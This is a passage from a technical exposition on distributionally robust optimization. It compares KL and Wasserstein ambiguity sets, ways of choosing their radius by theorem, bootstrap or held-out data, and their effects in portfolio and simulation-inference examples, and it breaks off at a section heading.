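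These applications assume that the nominal model generates the data, which puts the true distribution at the centre of the set. An investor's fear that the model is wrong may therefore be, in Anderson and colleagues' phrase, "just in his head". The results are evidence about whether doubt can explain prices, but they do not show how well investors would do if the model were wrong.

### Chi-square radii

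When the nominal distribution is a sample and not an economist's model, statistical theory supplies another way to choose the radius. Kuhn and colleagues credit a 2013 paper by Ben-Tal, den Hertog and three co-authors, and a 2016 paper by Wang, Glynn and Ye, with introducing sets that contain every distribution near a nominal one. The theorem behind the radius, as Ma and colleagues state it, concerns a true distribution and an estimate of it that belong to the same family with d adjustable parameters. For a large number of observations n, 2n times the KL divergence between them approximately follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. A radius with 95% coverage is therefore:

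r = (95th percentile of chi-square with d degrees of freedom) / 2n

If the uncertain quantity can take m known values, only m − 1 of the probabilities can be chosen freely, because all m must add up to one. With m = 10 and n = 100, the percentile is 16.92 and the radius is about 0.085.

This radius protects against errors in all ten probabilities, but the decision-maker only needs a bound on expected loss. Under the small-radius approximation, the worst-case expected loss is the sample average plus √(2r) standard deviations. Setting r = 3.84/(2n), where 3.84 is the 95th percentile of chi-square with one degree of freedom, makes this the sample average plus 1.96 standard errors, which is the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval. For n = 100, the radius is about 0.019.

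That calculation applies to a decision fixed in advance. Lam, and separately Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, showed that one degree of freedom is also enough in large samples to cover the lowest expected loss of any decision, under conditions such as a unique best decision. The decision chosen from the data typically has a true expected loss very close to that minimum, so the result is useful even though it does not bound the expected loss of every decision at once.

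If the decision-maker groups the hundred losses into ten equal bands and uses their midpoints, the certificate is 0.617 with the larger radius and 0.556 with the smaller one. The smaller set contains the true distribution in only about 8% of samples, the probability that a chi-square variable with nine degrees of freedom falls below 3.84. Yet its certificate is still an upper bound on the lowest achievable expected loss in about 97.5% of large samples. This is because the estimated probabilities can be wrong in nine independent ways, and most of those errors hardly change the expected loss. A set that nearly always excludes the true distribution can therefore still give a good bound, but justifying that bound requires an argument that doesn't rely on the set containing the true distribution.

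The chi-square and detection rules give similar radii when the unknown is an average of normal shocks. A radius of 1.92/n corresponds to a detection error probability of about 16%, while a detection error probability of 10% requires a radius of about 3.3/n. Neither rule requires tuning on held-out data, and both radii shrink in proportion to 1/n.

Ma and colleagues warn that the coverage claim depends on choosing the right family. If a decision-maker assumes normal returns but the true returns are lognormal, adjusting the mean and variance cannot make the family correct, and the stated confidence level may be meaningless.

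### What no radius includes

If a candidate gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the nominal distribution, the ratio qᵢ/pᵢ is infinite, and so is the divergence. A KL set around a sample therefore contains only distributions on the observed values. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, describe the worst case as chosen by an adversary who reweights the sample subject to a budget. The adversary cannot add observations.

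For the hundred recorded losses, the most extreme reweighting puts all the probability on the largest loss, which is 0.995. Its divergence from the sample is log 100, or about 4.6. The certificate is 0.995 at any radius of log 100 or more, and lower at smaller radii. The true expected loss is about 10.5, because an unrecorded event with a 1% chance causes a loss of 1,000. The true distribution has infinite divergence from the sample, so no finite radius makes the set large enough to include it.

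However, this distribution belongs in the set under the detection rule. Suppose a statistician must choose between the sample distribution, under which the event is impossible, and a distribution that gives the event a 1% chance and otherwise matches the sample. The statistician errs only if the second distribution is true and the event never appears in 100 draws, which happens 37% of the time under that distribution. The detection error probability is half of that, about 18%, well above a minimum of 10%. Sizing a KL set by detection error therefore doesn't ensure that it contains every model the data could have missed, because a KL set of any size excludes distributions that give weight to unrecorded outcomes.

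Continuous losses raise a further difficulty. A new draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of exactly repeating a recorded value, so the true distribution has infinite divergence from the sample even without any rare event. Coverage of the whole distribution is then zero at every radius. (The radius with one degree of freedom still works in large samples, because it never relied on membership.)

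Decision-makers can avoid this by using a smooth nominal distribution, as Hansen and Sargent do. A normal distribution gives some probability to every range of values, so a KL set around it can include outcomes that nobody has recorded. But its tails are so thin that distributions within a small radius still give extreme events little probability. If the loss instead has a heavy tail under the nominal distribution, such as a lognormal tail, M is infinite for every θ, and so is the certificate at every positive radius. Ma and colleagues therefore use other divergences for heavy tails, including the Cressie–Read family, which for suitable parameter values penalizes large likelihood ratios more heavily than KL does.

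Anderson and colleagues work in continuous time, where frequent enough observations reveal the volatility of a quantity that moves without jumps almost exactly. Any rival model with a different volatility is then easy to detect, so their set contains models with slower growth but none with larger ordinary shocks. They note that real data arrive at intervals, which makes volatility less certain than the mathematics implies. The omission is still serious for anyone worried about a more volatile future.

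### Reversing the divergence

One remedy is to measure the divergence in the other direction, from the sample to the candidate. With n distinct observations:

D(P̂‖Q) = Σ (1/n) log( (1/n) / qᵢ )

The sum covers only observed values, so a candidate can put probability elsewhere without making the divergence infinite. If it puts a share ε of its probability on unobserved values, the divergence is smallest when the remaining 1 − ε is spread evenly over the observations, which gives −log(1 − ε). A set of radius r therefore allows up to 1 − exp(−r) of the probability to lie anywhere among the outcomes the decision-maker has declared possible. This is about 1.9% for a radius of 0.019 and 8.1% for a radius of 0.085.

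Suppose the true distribution in the running example puts 99% of its probability evenly on the hundred recorded losses and 1% on a loss of 1,000. The divergence in this direction is −log 0.99, or about 0.01, so both sets contain the true distribution. If the decision-maker declares that losses can reach 1,000, the certificate for the smaller radius is about 0.019 × 1,000 + 0.981 × 0.5, or 19.5. This exceeds the true expected loss of 10.5, as it should.

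This version also fits the idea of detection better. If a candidate distribution puts a share ε of its probability on unobserved values, n draws from it will miss all of those values with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. A set of radius r admits the candidate only if this probability is at least exp(−nr). With a hundred observations and a radius of 0.019, that threshold is about 15%. The radius therefore limits how unlikely such a miss can be under any distribution in the set.

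The drawback is that the certificate depends heavily on the largest loss declared possible. With the same hundred observations, a ceiling of 100 would reduce the certificate to about 2.4, well below the true expected loss, while a ceiling of one million would raise it to about 19,000, and having no ceiling would make it infinite. When the ceiling is high, the method comes close to minimizing a weighted sum of the average recorded loss and the worst loss on the declared list, so an outcome that nobody has observed may determine the decision. That may be right for a flood or a bank failure, but only if the decision-maker has a good reason for the ceiling.

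The probability that the set allows for unrecorded outcomes also shrinks as data accumulate. With a radius of 1.92/n, the set allows an unrecorded event to have a probability of 1% up to 191 observations, but not after that. This is reasonable if the event could have appeared in the record, because 191 draws would miss a 1% event only about 15% of the time. If the event could never have been recorded, the set still excludes that probability, even though the additional observations provide no evidence against it.

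### How good a standard is detectability?

Detectability gives the decision-maker a reason to leave models out. If fifty years of data clearly contradict a model of the past, it seems excessive to base today's policy on the fear that that model was true. The rule also improves on choosing θ by intuition, because most people can form some view of a 10% chance of error but not of a θ of 4.

Anderson and colleagues describe their test as "by design too simple". It compares only two models, assumes they are equally likely, and requires a choice after a fixed amount of data. It also weights both kinds of error equally, although wrongly trusting a dangerous model can do far more harm than needless caution. Their paper gives no theoretical justification for setting the minimum at 10%. They also assume that the decision-maker never uses new data to improve the model, arguing that telling the models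 apart would take too long to matter to someone who discounts the future.

A more basic limitation is that the test concerns the process that generated the existing data. Detectability is a sensible guide to how large sampling error may be, but it does not bound how far conditions may change after the decision. Hansen and Sargent acknowledge in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* that data are often not "rich" in the respects that matter for decisions.

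In the growth model above, the detection error probability for zero consumption growth over the past 200 quarters is about one in a trillion, so the rule excludes it. This is overwhelming evidence that growth was not zero on average over those fifty years. Whether growth could fall to zero next year is a separate question, but the rule uses the same evidence to exclude that possibility too.

A decision-maker could instead apply the test to the data that would arrive after a change. If growth stopped, the detection error probability would take about seven quarters to fall to 10%. Using N = 7 in place of N = 200 raises the radius per quarter from about 0.016 to 0.47, enough to include average growth close to zero. This seems better when conditions may change, because it ties the size of the set to how long a change could continue before anyone responded. It works best for changes that cause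 damage gradually. A crash severe enough to be obvious from a single quarter's figures would still be outside the set, even though the losses would have happened before those figures arrived.

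## Portfolio choice with a Wasserstein set meant to contain the truth

An investor wants to divide money among ten assets using N years of past returns. Next year's combination of ten returns will almost certainly be new, so a KL set around the past returns cannot contain the true distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use this problem to test a Wasserstein set, which can contain the true distribution because its distributions can give probability to combinations that are not in the data.

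### Moving probability instead of reweighting it

Suppose the record consists of three losses, 1, 2 and 6, each with probability one third. A candidate distribution gives the same probability to losses of 2, 3 and 10. One way to turn the record into the candidate is to leave the probability at 2 in place, move the probability at 6 to 3, and move the probability at 1 to 10. The distances are 0, 3 and 9, with an average of 4. Keeping the losses in order, by moving 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 6 to 10, gives distances of 1, 1 and 4, with an average of 2. No other plan has a smaller average, so the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 2.

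A plan may split the probability at one point among several destinations, and the Wasserstein distance is the lowest average distance that any plan achieves. When each outcome is a list of ten returns, we also have to define the distance between two lists. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn add up the absolute differences across the assets.

A Wasserstein set of radius 2 around the record contains this candidate, but no KL set does. Moving the loss of 6 even slightly, to 6.01, makes the KL divergence infinite, though the Wasserstein distance is only about 0.003. A Wasserstein set around a sample can therefore also contain continuous distributions.

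### From infinitely many distributions to one price

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that finding the worst distribution in the set often reduces to an ordinary optimization problem, even though the set contains infinitely many distributions. For a fixed decision, let h(z) be the loss at outcome z, and let z₁, …, z_N be the recorded outcomes.

For any distribution Q in a set of radius r, some plan turns the record into Q by moving probability an average distance of at most r. (If no plan attains the minimum exactly, one comes as close as needed.) Charge a price λ for each unit of distance. The average charge is at most λr, so:

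expected loss under Q ≤ λr + average of [ h(destination) − λ × distance moved ]

For probability that starts at zᵢ, the term in brackets cannot exceed its highest value over all possible destinations. Therefore:

expected loss under Q ≤ λr + (1/N) Σ sup over z of [ h(z) − λ|z − zᵢ| ]

The right-hand side no longer depends on Q, and the bound holds for every λ that is zero or more. The worst-case expected loss is therefore at most:

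min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + (1/N) Σ sup over z of [ h(z) − λ|z − zᵢ| ] }

This is the dual form of the problem. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that it equals the worst-case expected loss when h is the maximum of finitely many concave functions and the possible outcomes form a closed convex set. For the portfolio problem, the dual is a linear program whose size does not grow with the radius. The multiplier λ also limits how fast the expected loss can rise if the true distribution lies beyond the radius.

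### A sliver of probability moved very far

When a worst-case distribution exists under these conditions, it can be built by splitting each recorded observation's probability into a few pieces and moving them an average distance of at most r. Sometimes no single distribution is the worst. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which the only recorded outcome is 0 and the loss is the amount by which the outcome exceeds 1. With a radius of 0.1, moving 1% of the probability to 10 uses the whole radius and gives an expected loss of 0.09. Moving 0.1% to 100 gives 0.099, and moving 0.01% to 1,000 gives 0.0999. As less probability is moved to a larger outcome, the expected loss approaches 0.1 but never reaches it.

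If the loss is the square of the outcome, moving the same small amounts of probability can raise the expected loss without limit. Moving 0.1% of the probability to an outcome of 100 adds 10 to the expected loss, and moving 0.01% to 1,000 adds 100. The certificate is therefore infinite at every positive radius unless the decision-maker caps the possible outcomes. This form of Wasserstein distance suits losses that grow at most linearly with the outcome.

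### Slope times radius

A loss has Lipschitz constant L if moving the outcome by some distance never changes the loss by more than L times that distance. Set λ = L in the dual. Moving probability then costs at least as much as it can add to the loss, so the best destination for each observation is where it already is. This gives:

worst-case expected loss ≤ average recorded loss + L × r

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that the two sides are equal when the loss is convex, L is its steepest slope, and the outcome can take any value.

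If L is the same for every decision, the extra term raises the certificate without changing the choice. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give the newsvendor as an example. At the prices used earlier, one customer fewer costs the seller at most 10, whatever the order. If demand could take any value, a Wasserstein set of any radius would therefore lead to the same order as the sample average. Demand cannot be negative, but this matters only when the radius is large. They suggest that this may be why sample averages do surprisingly well in such problems.

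In the portfolio problem, the slope depends on the decision. Their investor minimizes the average loss plus ten times the average loss in the worst 20% of years. An extra unit of loss in one of those years counts once in the first term and 10/0.2 = 50 times in the second, so the steepest slope is 51 per unit of portfolio loss. If the assets' returns change by a total of t, the portfolio's return changes by at most t times its largest weight. The robust investor therefore minimizes:

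objective on the sample + 51 × r × (largest weight in the portfolio)

The ambiguity set therefore acts as a penalty on putting too much money in one asset. As the radius grows, the penalty outweighs the data, and the portfolio moves to equal weights of 10% each. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn credit this result to Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal.

The result depends on the choice of distance. If the investor measures the distance between two years by the largest change in any one asset, the robust adjustment is proportional to the sum of the weights, which is always 1. *Multi-period Mean-Expectile Portfolio Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) points out that the adjustment is then the same for every portfolio. An investor who expects the set to encourage diversification therefore has to check which distance it uses.

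### The radius that contains the truth

Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved the theorem that links the radius to the sample size. In the form that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use, it covers independent samples from a true distribution P with light tails. If there are d uncertain quantities, with d not equal to 2, and r is at most 1, then:

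probability that W(P, P̂) ≥ r is at most c₁ exp(−c₂ N r^max(d, 2))

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, P̂ is the empirical distribution, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. For 95% coverage, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the radius:

r = [ log(c₁/0.05) / (c₂N) ]^(1/max(d, 2))

With one uncertain quantity and N observations, the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many observations. With d uncertain quantities, where d is more than two, it shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many. An investor with ten assets and 30 years of returns would therefore need 1,024 times as much data, or about 31,000 years of returns, to halve the radius.

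No proof can improve this rate in general. Fournier and Guillin show that the typical distance shrinks this slowly when outcomes are spread evenly over a cube. The distance shrinks slowly because a sample leaves most of a high-dimensional space empty. Splitting the range of each of ten returns in half produces 1,024 cells, and 300 observations leave at least 724 of them empty. Any probability that the true distribution gives to an empty cell must be moved to an observation in another cell.

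### The assumption about the tails

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assume that, for some exponent a above 1, the average of exp(|ξ|^a) under the true distribution is a finite number A, where |ξ| is the size of the outcome. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d, a and A, so calculating the radius requires an upper bound on A.

That limit is hard to estimate from the sample, because rare large outcomes contribute most of the average. For the hundred recorded losses between 0 and 1, with a just above 1, the sample average is about 1.7. If there is also a 1% chance of a loss of 1,000, the true average is more than 10^432. The losses are still bounded, so this distribution satisfies the assumption and the theorem applies to it. But a decision-maker who set A near 1.7 would calculate constants that don't apply to this distribution.

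The 95% guarantee therefore holds only if the true distribution belongs to a second set, which contains the distributions with A below the assumed limit. Nobody estimated that set from the data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn anticipate this objection and correctly point out that heavy tails cause trouble for ordinary sample averages too, though sample averages have no 95% coverage guarantee.

Fournier and Guillin also prove weaker bounds for heavier tails. The least demanding of these requires the average of |ξ|^q to be finite for some q above 2. Under that condition, the probability of a miss may fall only as a power of N. The Amazon book sales mentioned earlier have a tail exponent of 1.2, so they don't meet even this condition. For a tail like that, Fournier and Guillin's lower bound implies that the typical distance shrinks no faster than about N^(−1/6), so halving it would take at least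 64 times as much data, even with a single uncertain quantity.

### The portfolio experiment

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn run their test on simulated returns, which satisfy the tail assumption and let them calculate the true performance of any portfolio. Each asset's return is the sum of a common factor and an individual factor, and all the factors are independent and normally distributed. The common factor has mean zero and standard deviation 2%. The individual factor for asset i has mean 3i% and standard deviation 2.5i%, if one reads the paper's percentages as standard deviations. Asset 1 returns 3% on average with little risk, while asset 10 returns 30% with about ten times as much individual risk. Short selling is not allowed.

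On this reading, the best portfolio is spread over the six riskiest assets, with no more than about 19% in any of them, and scores −1.35 on the investor's objective, where lower is better. Equal weights score −1.07. A certain return of 1% would score −0.11, so the two portfolios are worth as much to this investor as certain returns of about 12.3% and 9.8%. An investor who holds equal weights therefore gives up the equivalent of 2.5 percentage points a year.

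Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn drew 200 datasets for each of three sample sizes (30, 300 and 3,000) and solved the problem for a range of radii. As the radius grew, the average portfolio moved towards equal weights. Out-of-sample performance improved up to a critical radius and then got worse. Reliability, the share of datasets in which the certificate was at least as high as the true objective, never fell as the radius grew, and it rose sharply towards 100% near the critical radius. They saw this in all their simulations but could not explain it theoretically.

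*Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern with 10, 100 and 500 training samples and radii from 0.0001 to 1. At every sample size, as the radius grew, performance rose to a peak and then declined, while the certificates became more reliable.

At the critical radius, the set cannot contain the true distribution, at least in the ten-asset market. In ten dimensions, the true distribution puts only limited probability close to any given point, so most of it lies some way from every recorded year. Using the peak of the density to bound that probability gives a minimum distance between the sample and the truth, which holds for every possible sample. The table gives this distance and the certificate that equal weights would have if the radius equalled it, assuming their score on the sample is the true −1.07.

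| Years of data | Distance from sample to truth, at least | Certificate for equal weights | Equivalent certain return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.42 | 1.05 | −9.5% |
| 300 | 0.33 | 0.61 | −5.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | −2.4% |

When the set is centred on the true distribution, equal weights become exactly optimal at a radius of about 0.17. So even with 3,000 years of data, a set large enough to contain the truth will typically lead the investor to ignore the differences between the assets. The certificate is valid but of little use, because it guarantees only that the portfolio is at least as good as a sure loss of 2.4%, when it is actually as good as a sure gain of 9.8%.

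As with KL sets, the certificate can be reliable at much smaller radii, because it only has to cover errors in the objective. For an equally weighted portfolio fixed in advance, with 300 years of data, a radius of about 0.016 should be enough in 95% of samples, a twentieth of the minimum distance in the table. A portfolio chosen from the data needs a somewhat larger radius to offset the optimizer's curse. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn accordingly advise against using the theorem's radius in practice and choose smaller ones by resampling or cross-validation.

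### When the market changes

These experiments test each portfolio on new returns from the distribution that produced the record, but future returns in actual markets may come from a different one. *Wasserstein Penalisation as an Endogenous Breadth Constraint in Penalised Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2026) compares a robust portfolio with equal weights in two separate periods. The robust portfolio beat equal weights by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a day in the first period and trailed by 0.04 to 0.05 points a day in the second. Two periods are too few to show which result is typical, but the reversal is a reason to doubt any ranking based on a single period.

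The paper also argues that researchers misattribute some of the gains from these methods. A robust portfolio is usually more diversified than the one it is compared with, and diversification alone may explain much of the improvement. This is plausible because the set's only effect in the formula above is to penalize the largest weight. A fair test would compare the robust portfolio with another that is equally diversified.

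### The missing event

The running example has 100 recorded losses between 0 and 1 and an unrecorded 1% chance of losing 1,000. If losses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a sample of 100 would typically lie about 0.03 from the true distribution. The loss is the outcome itself, so L = 1 and a radius of 0.03 gives a certificate of 0.53, whereas the true expected loss is about 10.5.

Turning the record into the true distribution requires moving 1% of the probability from an average loss of 0.5 to a loss of 1,000. The distance between them is therefore 0.01 × 999.5, or about 10, more than 300 times the apparent sampling error. A set of radius 0.03 contains distributions that allow a loss of 1,000, but only with a probability of up to about 0.003%.

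The figure of 0.03 is misleading if the event was possible all along. Fournier and Guillin note that when a distribution has two separate parts, the distance between sample and truth is at least the gap between the parts times the error in the sample's share of either one. The gap here is 999. A sample of 100 typically gets the event's share wrong by about 0.7 percentage points, so the typical distance is about 7. Reducing it to 0.03 takes about seven million observations. A decision-maker whose record happens to lack the event cannot tell from it that the distance exceeds 0.03. If the record could never have contained the event, the distance stays near 10 at any sample size.

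A decision-maker with some other reason to fear such an event can set the radius at 10. The certificate is then 10.5, which matches the true expected loss. Unlike the reversed KL set, a Wasserstein set requires no ceiling on losses here. Choosing the radius requires only the product of the event's probability and its size, so a radius of 10 covers a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and also a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000. The drawback is that the set also allows every other change of the same average distance. In the portfolio problem, a radius chosen to cover a rare crash could easily exceed 0.17, and the investor would then hold equal weights whatever the record contained.

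## Choosing the radius by theorem, by resampling or by held-out data

Methods of choosing the radius can give very different values for the same data. In *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on Two Moons, a standard test problem, using 1,024 simulated data points.

| Method | Radius | Computing time | Does the set contain the true distribution? |
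|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | 8.90 | almost none | in at least 95% of samples |
| Bootstrap | 0.129 | 34 seconds | in roughly 95% of samples |
| Held-out data | about 0.001 | over 1,000 seconds | no guarantee |

The test problem is to infer a simulator's parameters from data. Scientists often have a program that turns chosen parameter values into data, but no formula for working back from data to parameters. Laplante and colleagues train a neural network on simulated pairs of parameters and data. Given new data, the network outputs a probability distribution over the parameters. Its loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the density it assigns to the true parameters. With too few simulations, such networks tend to be overconfident, meaning the regions to which they assign 95% probability contain the true parameters less than 95% of the time.

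To counter this, the researchers minimize the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein set around the simulated pairs. They measure distance by the root mean square of the distances moved, whereas the portfolio study used the plain average. Each Two Moons pair has two parameters and two data values, so it is a point in four dimensions.

### What each method calculates

Fournier and Guillin's theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it doesn't give a number. Laplante and colleagues use a later bound by Fournier with explicit constants. For outcomes in a four-dimensional box that extends 1.12 in each direction from its centre, the bound on the typical distance between sample and truth is:

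2 × 1.12 × √(0.73 log n + 1.26) / n^(1/4)

With n = 1,024 this is about 1.00. The bound measures the gap between two points by their largest difference in any coordinate, and converting to straight-line distance doubles the bound. It also limits only an average over samples. Markov's inequality turns it into a 95% guarantee but multiplies the radius by another √20, or 4.47, which brings it to 8.90.

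No two points in the box are more than 4.48 apart, so a set of radius 8.90 contains every distribution on the box, and the simulations rule out none of them. By the same formula, the radius falls below 4.48 only after about 31,000 simulations. Even then the guarantee does not strictly hold, because the box contains only 95% of the true distribution's probability.

The bootstrap treats the sample as if it were the true distribution. It draws 1,024 pairs from the sample at random, allowing repeats, and measures the Wasserstein distance between this resample and the original. It repeats this 1,000 times and sets the radius to the distance that 95% of the resamples stay within. This takes only 34 seconds because it doesn't train any networks.

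Drawing more resamples removes the randomness of the bootstrap procedure but not the error from using the sample in place of the true distribution, although Laplante and colleagues state that enough resamples make the bootstrap's error negligible. For the hundred recorded losses in the running example, the bootstrap radius (with the plain average distance) is about 0.06 however many resamples one draws, while the true distribution, which includes the unrecorded event, is about 10 away.

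The held-out method sets aside 10% of the pairs. For each trial radius between 0.001 and 10, the researchers train a network on the remaining pairs and check how well its predicted probabilities match the held-out pairs. A search algorithm uses the results so far to pick the next radius. After ten trials, they take the best radius and retrain on all the data. On another problem of the same size, the whole procedure took 1,521 seconds, compared with 93 seconds for training once at a fixed radius.

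The held-out radius for Two Moons is close to 0.001, the smallest value the search allowed, so a wider search might have chosen a smaller one. A small radius is unsurprising here because ordinary training already gives nearly accurate probabilities on this problem. The theorem and the bootstrap estimate how far the sample lies from the truth, while the held-out method finds how much robustness helps the network, and the two can differ widely.

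The larger radii would also make the training method less reliable. Laplante and colleagues replace the exact worst-case loss with the average loss plus a penalty, equal to the radius times the root mean square slope of the loss at the simulated pairs. This approximation omits a term that grows with the square of the radius, so it is reasonable at a radius of 0.001 but hard to defend at 8.90.

### Covering only the best decision

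A radius far smaller than the distance to the true distribution can still be large enough, partly because the decision-maker wants a good decision and doesn't need to know the whole distribution. As Blanchet and colleagues describe it, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy's profile inference chooses the smallest radius at which, with 95% probability, at least one distribution in the set has the same best decision as the true distribution. That distribution may differ from the true one in every other way.

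To calculate the radius, one finds the shortest distance from the sample to any distribution that would make the truly best decision optimal. For example, if the decision is an estimate of ten quantities and the loss is the squared straight-line distance between the estimate and the next observation, the best decision is the vector of true means. The smallest change that gives the sample those means is to shift every observation by the error in the sample means, so the required distance is the size of that error.

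If the ten quantities are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, a sample of 300 gives an error below 0.247 with 95% probability. But the true distribution is at least 1.25 away from every possible sample of 300, so a set of radius 0.247 never contains it.

For this loss, the robust decision is the vector of sample means at any radius, so the radius affects only the certificate. With the root-mean-square distance and a radius of 0.247, the certificate is typically about 11.6, while the true expected loss is about 10.0. The certificate would be too low only if the average loss in the sample were more than five standard errors below its usual value. A radius of 1.25 would raise the certificate to about 19.4, and the set still might not contain the true distribution.

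Profile inference guarantees only that the set includes a distribution under which the right decision is optimal, which doesn't by itself make the certificate valid. Blanchet and colleagues report that it gives sensible results in regression, where the radius can act as the weight of a penalty on large coefficients. The resulting weights are similar to those statisticians had already derived for the LASSO, a widely used method with such a penalty.

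### Covering only the losses

A decision-maker who wants a certificate can choose the radius to cover the expected losses of all the candidate decisions. Gao and others showed that for suitable losses this radius can shrink in proportion to N^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions, much faster than the N^(−1/d) rate for covering the distribution.

Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, prove a result of this kind for predicting a percentile of one quantity from several others. (The newsvendor's best order is a percentile of demand.) For any fixed prediction rule, the loss depends on the outcome only through the prediction error, which is a single number. The sample therefore only has to represent the distribution of that number well, and if the distribution's tails are not too heavy, the typical error in representing it falls in proportion to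 1/√N. Covering all prediction rules at once raises the constant and changes the rate only by a logarithmic factor.

Their theorem also makes a much weaker assumption about the tails than the portfolio guarantee did, namely that the average of |ξ|^s is finite for some s above 2.

The constants, however, are too large for practical use. For predicting a median from ten variables, one term makes the radius at least 1,247/√N, so reaching a radius of 0.1 would take more than 150 million observations. The theorem shows how fast to shrink the radius as data accumulate, but the starting value has to come from elsewhere. Its assumptions about the loss also exclude some applications. Laplante and colleagues chose a theorem with the slower rate because it allows the more general losses of their neural networks.

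### Which exclusions are harmless

These results hold because most differences between two distributions hardly affect the expected loss of a given decision. The investor from the previous section holds ten assets in equal amounts. If next year's returns are 10 percentage points higher than in the record for five assets and 10 points lower for the other five, the investor's return does not change. But the distance used by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn adds up the changes across assets, so the new distribution is 1.0 away from the old one, more than sixty times the radius of 0.016 that was large enough for a reliable certificate.

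If all ten returns fall by 10 points, the distance is again 1.0, but this investor loses 10 points. The distance alone therefore doesn't show whether a change harms the investor. The harmless change would also harm an investor who held only the five assets that fell. Someone who chooses a portfolio after seeing the data therefore needs a bound that holds for every portfolio under consideration, as in Gao's approach.

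Sampling errors usually spread across many directions, only a few of which affect a given decision. There is no similar reason to expect the effects of a change in conditions to spread out. A recession can lower all ten asset returns together, and a set sized for sampling error then excludes the shift that causes the losses.

### What a little robustness buys

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, ask how the amount of robustness affects the mean and variance of the reward on new data. They study penalties based on KL divergence and similar measures. Their parameter δ is the inverse of the penalty θ per unit of divergence, so a larger δ means more robustness and corresponds to a larger radius.

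When δ is small, the worst-case problem is almost the same as maximizing:

expected reward − (δ/2) × variance of the reward

Small changes to the decision that maximizes expected reward hardly affect the expected reward. Robustness moves the decision by an amount proportional to δ, so the expected reward falls only in proportion to δ². The variance is usually not flat at that decision, and it falls in proportion to δ.

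For example, suppose investing x in a project pays xY and costs x²/2, where Y is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The best investment is 1, and the robust investment is 1/(1 + δ).

| δ | Robust investment | Expected reward | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.496 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.486 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

Setting δ to 0.1 reduces the variance by 17% and the expected reward by less than 1%. The tradeoff is much worse at δ = 1, where the expected reward falls by a quarter.

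Robustness can even raise the average reward when the decision is based on a sample. Suppose the investor knows the standard deviation of Y but estimates its mean from ten observations. Without robustness, the investment equals the sample mean, which varies from sample to sample. This variation lowers the average reward because the expected reward curves downwards on both sides of its peak. The robust investment varies less, so the expected reward on new data is 0.455 with δ = 0.1, compared with 0.450 without robustness. Gotoh and colleagues show that this effect shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, and that robustness can instead lower the average reward.

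The average reward is therefore a poor guide to δ. In the example, it is highest at δ = 1/n, so an investor with a thousand observations who tunes for the average alone would set δ to 0.001 and barely reduce the variance. Gotoh and colleagues argue that variance matters even to someone who does not mind fluctuating rewards, because it measures how quickly the expected reward falls when the model is slightly wrong. Their argument covers only the errors their penalties allow, which are changes in the weights of recorded outcomes.

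Their calibration method uses the bootstrap:

1. Draw many resamples from the data.
2. For each resample, solve the robust problem at every value of δ on a list.
3. Test each decision on the original data, recording the mean and variance of the reward.
4. For each δ, average the means and variances across resamples, and add to the variance the spread of the means.
5. Plot the mean against the variance, and choose a δ beyond which further reductions in variance become expensive.

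They applied this to 50 months of returns, from April 1968 to June 1972, on ten US industry portfolios. They judged values of δ from 2 to 5 reasonable, while tuning for the mean alone would have selected 0. KL sets at the 90%, 95% and 99% confidence levels corresponded to δ values of 30, 31 and 33, and even a 20% level corresponded to 23. These sets guard against errors in the probabilities of all fifty months, most of which matter little to the investor.

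In three later periods of 50 months each, portfolios with a higher δ had lower average utility and lower variance, as the theory predicts. The portfolios from the high-confidence sets had substantially lower average utility. This is a useful test because the later data might have come from different conditions, although three periods from one market can't establish a general rule. The theory assumes smooth rewards, large samples and a small δ. The last step of the method also depends on judgement, so two investors looking at the same plot could reasonably choose different values.

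### Noise and the choice of score

Held-out scores are noisy when data are scarce, which is also when robustness matters most. With 1,024 simulations, Laplante and colleagues have only about 102 held-out pairs for judging each radius. They measure miscalibration with a simple statistical model because a more flexible one would overfit so few points, and they acknowledge that the simple model can miss some errors.

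They compared their method with ordinary training and two other cautious methods on four simulators, and it had the lowest prediction loss overall. But on Lotka–Volterra, a predator-prey model, it remained slightly overconfident with 1,024 simulations. They suggest that a larger radius might have helped, so the held-out procedure seems to have chosen too small a radius in this case.

The chosen radius also depends on the score. On Lotka–Volterra with 2,048 simulations, prediction loss on test data was lowest at a radius of 0.14. The error in how often the 95% regions contained the true parameters fell almost steadily as the radius grew, so choosing by that score would tend to give an overly cautious network. The researchers' preferred measure of miscalibration was lowest at an intermediate radius, but a variant of it led to overconfident networks. A decision-maker therefore has to decide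 what the robustness is for before held-out data can help choose the radius.

### Losing the certificate

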